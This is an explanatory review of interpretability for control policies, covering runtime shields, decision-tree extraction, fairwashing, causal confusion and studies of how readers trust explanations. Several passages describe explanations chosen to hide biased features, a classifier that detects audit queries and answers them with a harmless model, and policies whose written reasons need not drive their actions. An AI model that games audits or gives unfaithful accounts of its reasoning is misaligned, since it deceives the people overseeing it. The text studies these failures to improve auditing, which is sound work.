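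The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the program matches the network, though a poor match means the shield overrides the network more often. In the eight tasks where Zhu and colleagues' networks had failed, the shields prevented every failure, often with few overrides. A pendulum with tighter limits failed in 41 of 1,000 runs without a shield, and the shield prevented all 41 failures by overriding 414 of 5 million decisions. Keeping the network also improved performance, as the shielded networks settled into a steady state faster than the programs alone in all 15 tasks. In cart-pole, the shielded network took 681 steps and the program took 1,913.

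*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler check. Its quadcopter shield calculates a safe command from a two-term formula and overrides the network's command whenever it differs from the safe one by more than 0.59. In effect, the shield forces the network to stay close to a readable policy. Across eight systems, the networks broke safety rules in 7 to 182 of 1,000 runs without shields and in none with them. These shields also intervened less often than Zhu and colleagues' (313 times on average, compared with 473). Shi and colleagues formally verified the formula, but they chose the 0.59 threshold with a search that counts violations in simulation, so that part of the safety case seems to rest on testing.

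A shield needs a good enough model of the physics to tell which actions are dangerous. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) proves its shield safe for a neural network's approximation of the physics, so the proof doesn't cover differences between the approximation and the real system. Checking every action also takes time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) saves time by verifying part of the network's state space in advance and using the shield only in the rest.

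A shield makes the combined system safer without explaining the network inside it. The overrides provide some information about the network, since each one marks a state in which it was about to leave the safe region, but leaving that region doesn't always lead to failure. In Zhu and colleagues' hardest task, an oscillator, about a quarter of the 93,703 overrides did not prevent anything unsafe.

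## Can two policies act alike for different reasons?

A readable policy can choose the network's action in every state anyone tests and still base its choices on different inputs. Rudin warned that explanations can do this. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that it can happen even with perfect agreement, then tested whether it misleads people. (Bastani also led the work on VIPER.)

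### Two features that always match

The proof needs only two features, x₁ and x₂. Readers would accept a decision based on x₁, but they consider x₂ forbidden, as race would be in a court. In the data, x₁ is a random number from a bell curve centred on 0, and x₂ always has the same value as x₁. The opaque model uses the forbidden feature, and its explanation uses the acceptable one:

model: yes if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise no

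explanation: yes if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise no

Because x₁ = x₂, the two conditions are always both true or both false, so the model and the explanation agree on every case that can occur. Someone who reads the explanation will conclude that the model ignores x₂, when x₂ is the only variable it uses. A larger test doesn't help, because x₁ = x₂ in every additional case too.

The model and the explanation give different answers when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but the data never contain such a case. If the two agreed on every possible combination of inputs, the explanation would be right about which inputs matter. The explanation's answer never changes with x₂, so the model's couldn't either. Even then, the model might reach its answers through quite different intermediate steps.

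Real features rarely match perfectly, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers the approximate case. It says that a flattering explanation will match the model closely if the acceptable features contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden ones, and if a readable model can make use of that information. The flattering explanation's rate of disagreement with the model is at most a + 2b + c, where

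- a is how often the best readable explanation disagrees with the model when it may use any feature
- b is how often the best opaque model limited to acceptable features disagrees with the original
- c is the agreement lost when a readable explanation of that limited model must also stick to acceptable features.

If a is 1%, b is 2% and c is 0.5%, there is an explanation that never mentions the forbidden features and agrees with the model in at least 94.5% of cases.

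### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its decisions, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

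They also point out that treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The example with x₁ and x₂ shows that this assumption can fail when the models are compared only on cases that actually occur.

People also can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation and deciding whether it makes sense. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input than demand perfect faithfulness, because any simplification loses something.

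### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their idea on US bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Their data covered about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

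The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules rated Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. The classifier correctly classified 83.3% of defendants in the test data. The researchers also fitted three sets of rules to the classifier's answers and controlled which features each set could mention.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier or one of the three explanations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

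| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules, and their written reasons support this. Of the three explanations, the students least trusted the one that matched the classifier most closely. They had all read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently had little effect.

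With 41 people in four groups, each percentage comes from about ten answers. The gap between 70% and 88% could be one or two people, so it is weak evidence that mentioning the wanted features increases trust. The gap between roughly 10% and the two high figures is too large to attribute to chance. The task was classification, with one decision per defendant, so the study doesn't measure how people read a policy that acts over time. The "opaque" model was also a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to students and find out what they thought of it.

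### How behaviour ties features together

In the bail data, features are correlated because of how people live and how courts treat them. In a control task, the agent's own actions can create the correlation. Suppose a cart-pole network responds only to the pole. When the pole leans right, the network drives the cart right to get underneath it, so the cart is usually moving right when the pole leans right. A tree could then match most of the network's pushes by testing only the cart's velocity. If someone shoves the cart left while the pole leans right, the network will push right and the tree will push left.

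An agent that keeps to certain paths creates correlations that hold only on those paths, and it may come to rely on them. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this effect policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) adds that such an agent can fail when it takes a different route through the same environment, even if the physics and the reward haven't changed. The network and the tree can both come to rely on such correlations, but not necessarily the same ones.

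The environment can also make features correlate. In Atari *Pong*, the opponent's paddle automatically follows the ball, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a list of the objects on the screen, then used VIPER to extract a tree from it. The tree positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the tree played no better than chance.

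Networks that had learned from the screen image failed in the same way. Yet their importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. Reading a tree therefore exposed a shortcut that the maps had not, which counts in favour of extraction. But the tree could only suggest that the network used this shortcut, because the correlation was so high that a tree testing the ball's height would have matched the network almost as well. Bastani and colleagues' *Pong* tree had no input for the opponent's paddle, so a tree like theirs would make a network that follows the opponent look like one that follows the ball.

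An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might by itself disrupt a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball and changes little else, and performance still falls.

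### Copies that learn the wrong cause

Sometimes the copy uses the wrong feature even though the original policy uses the right one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The driver brakes for pedestrians, and a light inside the car comes on whenever the driver brakes. The recordings show the light, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

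"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests the effect of adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of networks that copied experts on five tasks. In *Pong*, the copy with this extra input predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings than the copy without it, but scored fewer points when it played. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a copy that received the car's past path made better predictions but had about 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a copy without that information.

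*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies repeating the previous action as the most frequent form of causal confusion. If a network changes its action once every 50 steps, repeating the previous action matches it 98% of the time, which is why a fitting method would choose that rule. Adding recent history to a tree's inputs, the usual fix for missing memory, makes the rule available to the tree.

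Causal confusion can lead a reader to distrust a good model, whereas the law students in the bail study trusted a bad one because its explanation looked good. For example, an engineer who found the brake-light rule in an extracted tree might reject a network that responds correctly to pedestrians.

The same problem appears in recent work on robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book out sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with sideways pulls, so the robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, even when there was a book on top, which then fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot relied on a compass that the wind disturbed, and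 it turned into walls when the wind changed direction.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

An organisation can also look for a misleading explanation on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use their title word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program that generates many rule lists approximating a model and looks for those with the lowest value of

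(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. The weights β and λ set how much this gap and the list's length count, respectively. A dishonest company could then publish whichever list looks best.

They tried this on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, which had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The list they selected had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. Gender was the second most important feature in the model but the least important in the list. For a model that predicts reoffending, the list reduced the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, which is low enough to make a careful reader suspicious.

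Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that the level of agreement between a model and its explanation often doesn't reveal the deception. On four datasets, they produced explanations that were at most half as unfair as the model but still agreed with it on more than 81% to 96% of people, depending on the dataset. The explanations did about as well on people whose data wasn't used to fit them. One explanation that matched a neural network on 95% of cases also matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

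High agreement puts some limit on how much of a gap in outcomes an explanation can hide, because a rule list that agreed with the model about every person would have exactly the same gap. But an explanation can hide which inputs the model uses without losing any agreement, as the example with x₁ and x₂ shows.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions comparing how often an explanation agrees with the model in each group, but this check can miss a careful manipulation. Suppose an explanation changes the answer from no to yes for 3.6% of women and from yes to no for 3.6% of men. It agrees with the model on 96.4% of each group, yet it shrinks the gap in yes answers between men and women from 13 points to 5.8. An auditor who can see the model's own decisions should calculate the gap from those.

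These experiments all concern classifiers, but policy extraction offers similar opportunities. Bastani and colleagues' *Pong* run produced 80 trees, and several from such a run may match the network about equally well. A researcher who publishes the one that makes the most sense is selecting for plausibility, perhaps without meaning to deceive.

### Breaking the correlation

The simplest remedy is to set the correlated features separately. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model outputs no and the explanation gives yes, so one query is enough to show that they differ. Someone testing a cart-pole network can change only the cart's velocity, keeping the pole's angle fixed, and see whether the push changes. Edits like this can also test a written claim about the network.

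De Haan and colleagues used interventions to decide which inputs a copy should use. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then searched for the best subset in two ways. The first queried the expert for its action in states where the subsets led to different actions. The second ran the copies and favoured the subsets that earned the most reward. Both methods found the right inputs for mountain car and a simulated hopping robot, but only the search by reward worked for the Atari games.

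Only querying the expert gives direct evidence about it. A search by reward finds inputs that are useful for playing the game, whether or not the expert uses them. If a *Pong* network follows the opponent's paddle, the search could settle on a copy that follows the ball. That copy would be a better replacement, but it would misrepresent how the network plays.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, tried a different approach on a version of cart-pole where a coloured square in the corner of the image shows the latest push. They started each episode from a random state, before any push could link the square's colour to the position of the cart and pole, so a statistical test can pick out the square as irrelevant. With the square masked, the copy did almost as well as one for which the researchers had covered the square by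 hand.

The method assumes that the expert doesn't itself rely on misleading features. This was reasonable for the paper's expert, a conventional controller that calculates the best force. But if the expert is a network whose reasons are unknown, we would still need to find out whether it relies on such features.

Interventions have limits even when someone can query the network freely. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased classifier detects queries that don't look like real data and routes them to a harmless classifier. A network not designed to deceive may also behave strangely in states that could never occur. Testing rare but possible combinations is safer, such as a right-leaning pole on a cart that someone has just shoved left.

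### Comparing several explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same bail classifier. A student could ask how the classifier treated defendants of different races, for example, and get rules organised by race. Only one of the six (17%) trusted the classifier, close to the 9.1% among students who had seen the classifier itself, though six people are too few for a reliable estimate. The tool also depends on users thinking to ask about race.

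Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. If the range is wide, any single explanation may make the model look fairer than it is. On their data, the range was wider for the model that predicts income than for the one that predicts reoffending.

Researchers could do something similar with an extracted policy for *Pong* by fitting one tree without the ball's position and another without the opponent's, then comparing how well each matches the network. If both match it about equally well, the researchers can't tell from the records which object the network follows and will have to separate the two objects to find out.

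### When the network is retired

If the tree replaces the network, only the tree's reasons matter. A court that used Explanation 3 in place of the bail classifier would never consider a defendant's race. But it would give the same answer as the classifier for 98.2% of defendants, so most of any unequal treatment would probably remain. A *Pong* tree that follows the opponent's paddle will do badly against an opponent that moves differently, regardless of what the original network used.

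A replacement is also easier to repair, because people can change its inputs or its training data. The book-pulling robot's success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting tree could play *Pong* with either a visible or an invisible opponent. But the repaired tree doesn't show that the networks trained on the screen image depend on the opponent.

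## What do people come to believe when they read an extracted policy?

The law students in the bail study read a set of rules and then said whether they trusted the model behind them. Trust is only one of the things researchers can measure in someone who reads a policy:

- whether readers can follow the policy, which means working out its action in a given state
- whether they trust it
- whether they can use it to predict what the network will do

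Only the readers' predictions test how well the readable policy matches the network, and they must be scored against the network to do so. Suppose a cart-pole tree agrees with its network in 80% of test states, and a reader predicts the tree's push correctly in 90% of them. Because there are only two possible pushes, a reader who is wrong about the tree is right about the network wherever the two policies disagree. If the reader's mistakes are equally common where the policies agree and where they disagree, the reader predicts the network correctly in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of states. A researcher who scores the answers against the tree will report 90%. If the test included only states where the policies disagree, a reader who predicted the tree perfectly would score 100% against the tree and 0% against the network.

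If the tree has replaced the network, there is nothing else to predict, and 90% is the right figure.

### Following a tree through *Ms. Pac-Man*

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes a study of 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning. They saw four states from *Ms. Pac-Man* and a decision tree fitted to a PPO network, and worked out which action the tree would take in each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. The participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would rely on it fully).

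The study therefore measured participants' trust and their ability to follow the tree. It scored answers against the tree's action, so a participant could answer everything correctly in a state where the network chose a different action.

Even a reader who follows the tree learns less here than they would for cart-pole, because the features are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen image, and the paper acknowledges that they have no explicit meaning. One path checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and then selects action 7. A reader can follow this path without finding out whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

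The paper concludes that its method increases trust in the agents. To show an increase, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as ratings from people who had watched the network play but had not seen the tree. The paper outlines a task in which participants watch clips of both policies and rate each one, but the only rating among the study's listed measures is for the tree.

Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants. They present the answers, times and ratings as charts, and conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. But the materials seem to have been mixed up. The four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, while the tree they say the questions are based on starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The questions fit the earlier paper's tree much better. The values in the second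 question, for example, follow the path described above to action 7. If participants saw the earlier tree, their ratings apply to a policy fitted to 36 states, not to the newer tree, which earned almost exactly the same return as its network.

### What people say and what they do

An older experiment on classifiers compared people's stated trust with their behaviour. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a system's labels. Depending on the group, the system was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

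Some groups also saw four words highlighted in each tweet as an explanation. These were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. To check that the two kinds of explanation differed in fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words. The classifiers chose the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time with the influential words, and 72% to 77% of the time with the random words. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

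The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire. They also counted how often people who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the system's wrong label, as a share of their opportunities to do so:

| System's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
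| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than the explanations did. For the medium-accuracy system, highlighting random words reduced trust, while highlighting influential words made no difference. For the most accurate system, both kinds of explanation reduced trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to reason as they do, and trust it less when the highlighted words don't fit that expectation.

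More worryingly, among people using the most accurate system, those who saw the influential words accepted its mistakes far more often than those who saw no explanation, even though they said they trusted it less. The numbers are small. The system made at most about one mistake in each person's 15 tweets, and the average group had about 32 people, so the comparison is between roughly a dozen people who accepted a mistake in one group and two in the other. The researchers say that this measure needs further validation. But if the effect is real, a faithful explanation can make people accept a wrong answer, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect this.

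The experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask people whether they find a system predictable. The classifier that was right 3% of the time always gave the opposite label to the one that was right 97% of the time, so anyone who could predict one could predict the other. Participants still rated the inaccurate one as much less predictable (about 2 compared with about 3), apparently because they were judging whether it was right.

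Readers may not notice when an extracted tree doesn't match its network, despite the random-word results. Random words look like nonsense, whereas a tree that leaves out a network's fault looks sensible, perhaps more sensible than an accurate tree would. Papenmeier and colleagues say that someone still needs to test explanations that seem meaningful but aren't faithful. The bail study did roughly that a year later, and most of its readers were misled. Someone reading a tree also usually has no network at hand to compare it with, while people labelling tweets can see for themselves when a label is wrong.

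### Putting a tree into words

Many people would rather read a sentence than a tree, and a language model can write that sentence. Qian and colleagues give a language model the tree and the current state. They prompt it to explain the agent's decision by tracing the path through the tree and to translate the numbers into a reason that suits the game.

In the *Ms. Pac-Man* example, the path ends at a leaf for action 7. The network chose action 7 in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this leaf. According to the language model's explanation, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its cutoff and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation also described the agent as having identified the state as a high-certainty one.

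This account attributes the tree's properties to the network. The cutoffs belong to the tree, and nobody has shown that the network uses anything like them. The 99.7% is the share of the leaf's states in which the network chose the same action, not a measure of how sure the network was. A network that gave action 7 a probability of only 0.51 whenever it chose that action could produce the same figure. A reader who saw only this account couldn't tell that a tree was involved.

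The language model's description can also misstate the tree. If a tree disagrees with its network in 5% of states and the language model misreports the tree's action in another 3%, the text can name the wrong action in up to 8% of states. The text can also give wrong reasons for an action, which comparing actions will not reveal. The prompt makes such mistakes more likely because it asks for a reason that suits the game, even though the features have no known meaning in it. In the printed example, the language model sensibly stuck to the feature numbers.

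### Testing each claim against the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, treat a language model's explanation as a list of guesses and test them on the policy itself. They trained three policies to play Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. One policy earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another for carrying more items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. A user might ask why a policy made a pickaxe instead of a sword. The method then works as follows:

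1. The language model drafts an answer, using tools that estimate which parts of the state mattered.
2. It splits the draft into claims that are specific enough to test.
3. It notes the evidence for each claim. A claim needs testing if it rests on an unreliable tool or on general knowledge of the game, or if it conflicts with the state, for example by calling a resource missing when it is there.
4. It plans up to three tests for each of these claims. A test either edits the state or searches for a change that would alter the policy's action.
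5. The tools run the policy on the edited states and record what it does.
6. The language model marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. It keeps the corroborated claims, removes or rewrites the refuted ones, and either drops the inconclusive ones or says that they are uncertain.

One draft might claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. This sounds right, since players need a stone pickaxe to mine iron. To test the claim, the method removes the iron from the state and runs the policy again. The claim is refuted if the policy still makes the pickaxe and corroborated if it does something else.

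Neither result is conclusive. If either of two conditions was enough to make the policy craft the pickaxe, removing the iron would not change its action even though iron mattered. A change in action might also have a cause other than the missing iron, such as the edited state being unlike anything in training. But the test can at least give evidence against the claim, which rereading the draft cannot.

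### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Kim and colleagues scored explanations by whether they helped to predict the original policy, which neither *Ms. Pac-Man* study did. The reader in their test was a language model, the same one that wrote the explanations. From each explanation, it wrote five predictions of the form "if the state changes in this way, the policy will do that". The researchers then made each change, ran the policy and counted how many predictions came true. They did this for 41 questions, and also had a language model rate how informative and fluent each explanation was:

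| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, with each claim tested | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Without tools, the language model wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were correct. Giving it tools barely helped. Asking it to reconsider its draft didn't help either, so the improvement came from testing the claims rather than from rewriting. When the researchers rescored both versions on identical drafts, testing the claims scored 0.22 higher than the general review and did better on 34 of the 41 questions.

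The score of 0.46 is the accuracy of one language model's predictions under one procedure. Kim and colleagues intend it only for comparing methods and warn against reading it as the share of statements that are true. When a smaller model made the predictions, the scores were lower, but the claim-testing method still ranked first. The predictions also depend on what each explanation contains, so an explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy.

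The scoring may favour the claim-testing method, because both rely on what the policy does in edited states. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give another method the same number of extra policy runs without targeting particular claims, so part of the gain might come from having watched the policy more. They also note that they did no study with people, so nobody knows whether these explanations would help a person predict the policies better.

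Any such study will need a group that gets no explanation. Kim and colleagues repeated their test on three well-known datasets, where random guessing would score 0.5. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.78, because it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the language model's score fell to 0.54. People have expectations too. Without having seen a good cart-pole controller's tree, most could predict its push when the pole is about to fall, so a study that counted those predictions would overstate how much the tree helped.

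### Policies that write out their own reasons

Some newer policies produce a written explanation with each action, which might seem to make a readable copy unnecessary. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that describes the scene and justifies a manoeuvre before it outputs a path. They used 200 samples to compare a version trained on demonstrations with one trained further by reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasons fitted the scene.

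The extra training often improved the path even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse. The evidence is weak because the 200 samples were split into several groups, and the researchers call the link between reasons and driving inconclusive. Still, it suggests that good driving isn't a reliable sign of truthful reasons.

Foutter and colleagues also trained a second model to check whether the steps of the account fit together, from the scene to the description, the justification, the decision and the path. They prove that if the action comes from the written steps, the account will pass a perfect version of this check. Passing doesn't prove that the action came from those steps, because a policy could choose its path some other way and still write a consistent account.

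An intervention is more informative, as it was for the pickaxe. Say the model writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If someone edits the tree out of the image and the car still changes lanes, the lane change did not depend on the tree. A written account is therefore open to the same doubts as an extracted decision tree, even when the policy that acts also writes the account.

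### Showing readers where the policies differ

People can't see from a tree how well it matches a network, so whoever presents the tree has to tell them, most simply by printing the agreement rate beside it. Papenmeier and colleagues' results give some reason to think readers need this help, since people reported the same trust in the most accurate system whether the highlighted words were influential or random. But neither that experiment nor the *Ms. Pac-Man* studies compared readers who saw a fidelity figure with readers who didn't, so they can't show whether printing one improves judgement.

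The agreement rate also has to be measured on the tree the reader sees. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but the agreement and return they report are for the full trees. A reader who applied those figures to the printed trees would probably think the printed trees are better than they are.

Readers can learn more from a separate agreement rate for each leaf of the tree. Qian and colleagues print these rates, although they don't present them as a warning. Each leaf shows how many recorded states reached it and the percentage of those states in which the network chose the leaf's action. On a cart-pole tree, one leaf might read "push left: 99% of 40,000 states" and another "push left: 58% of 1,200 states". An engineer would know not to rely on the second leaf. The percentages come from the data used to fit the tree, so they are likely to be too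 high for leaves with few states. They are also averages, so even a leaf at 99% can hide a rare fault.

While the network is running, software can also compare the two policies at every step and hide the tree's explanation whenever they choose different actions. There is good reason to do this, because if the network pushes right while the tree chooses left, the tree's path explains an action the network didn't take. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose method removes or rewrites claims that fail a test. This made the explanations much more useful for prediction without making them less informative. The result supports hiding a tree's explanations only indirectly, because the method edits claims within an explanation and the reader was a language model.

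Hiding explanations leaves gaps where the network does something the tree doesn't capture, which may be when an engineer most wants an explanation. The explanations that remain can still give the wrong reason for the right action. Kim and colleagues caution that people may take the word "verified" as a guarantee and check less carefully. Hiding explanations could have a similar effect. If a tree agrees with its network 80% of the time and the display hides the other 20%, the engineer will never see them disagree. The display should therefore also show how often it has hidden an explanation and what the network did each time.
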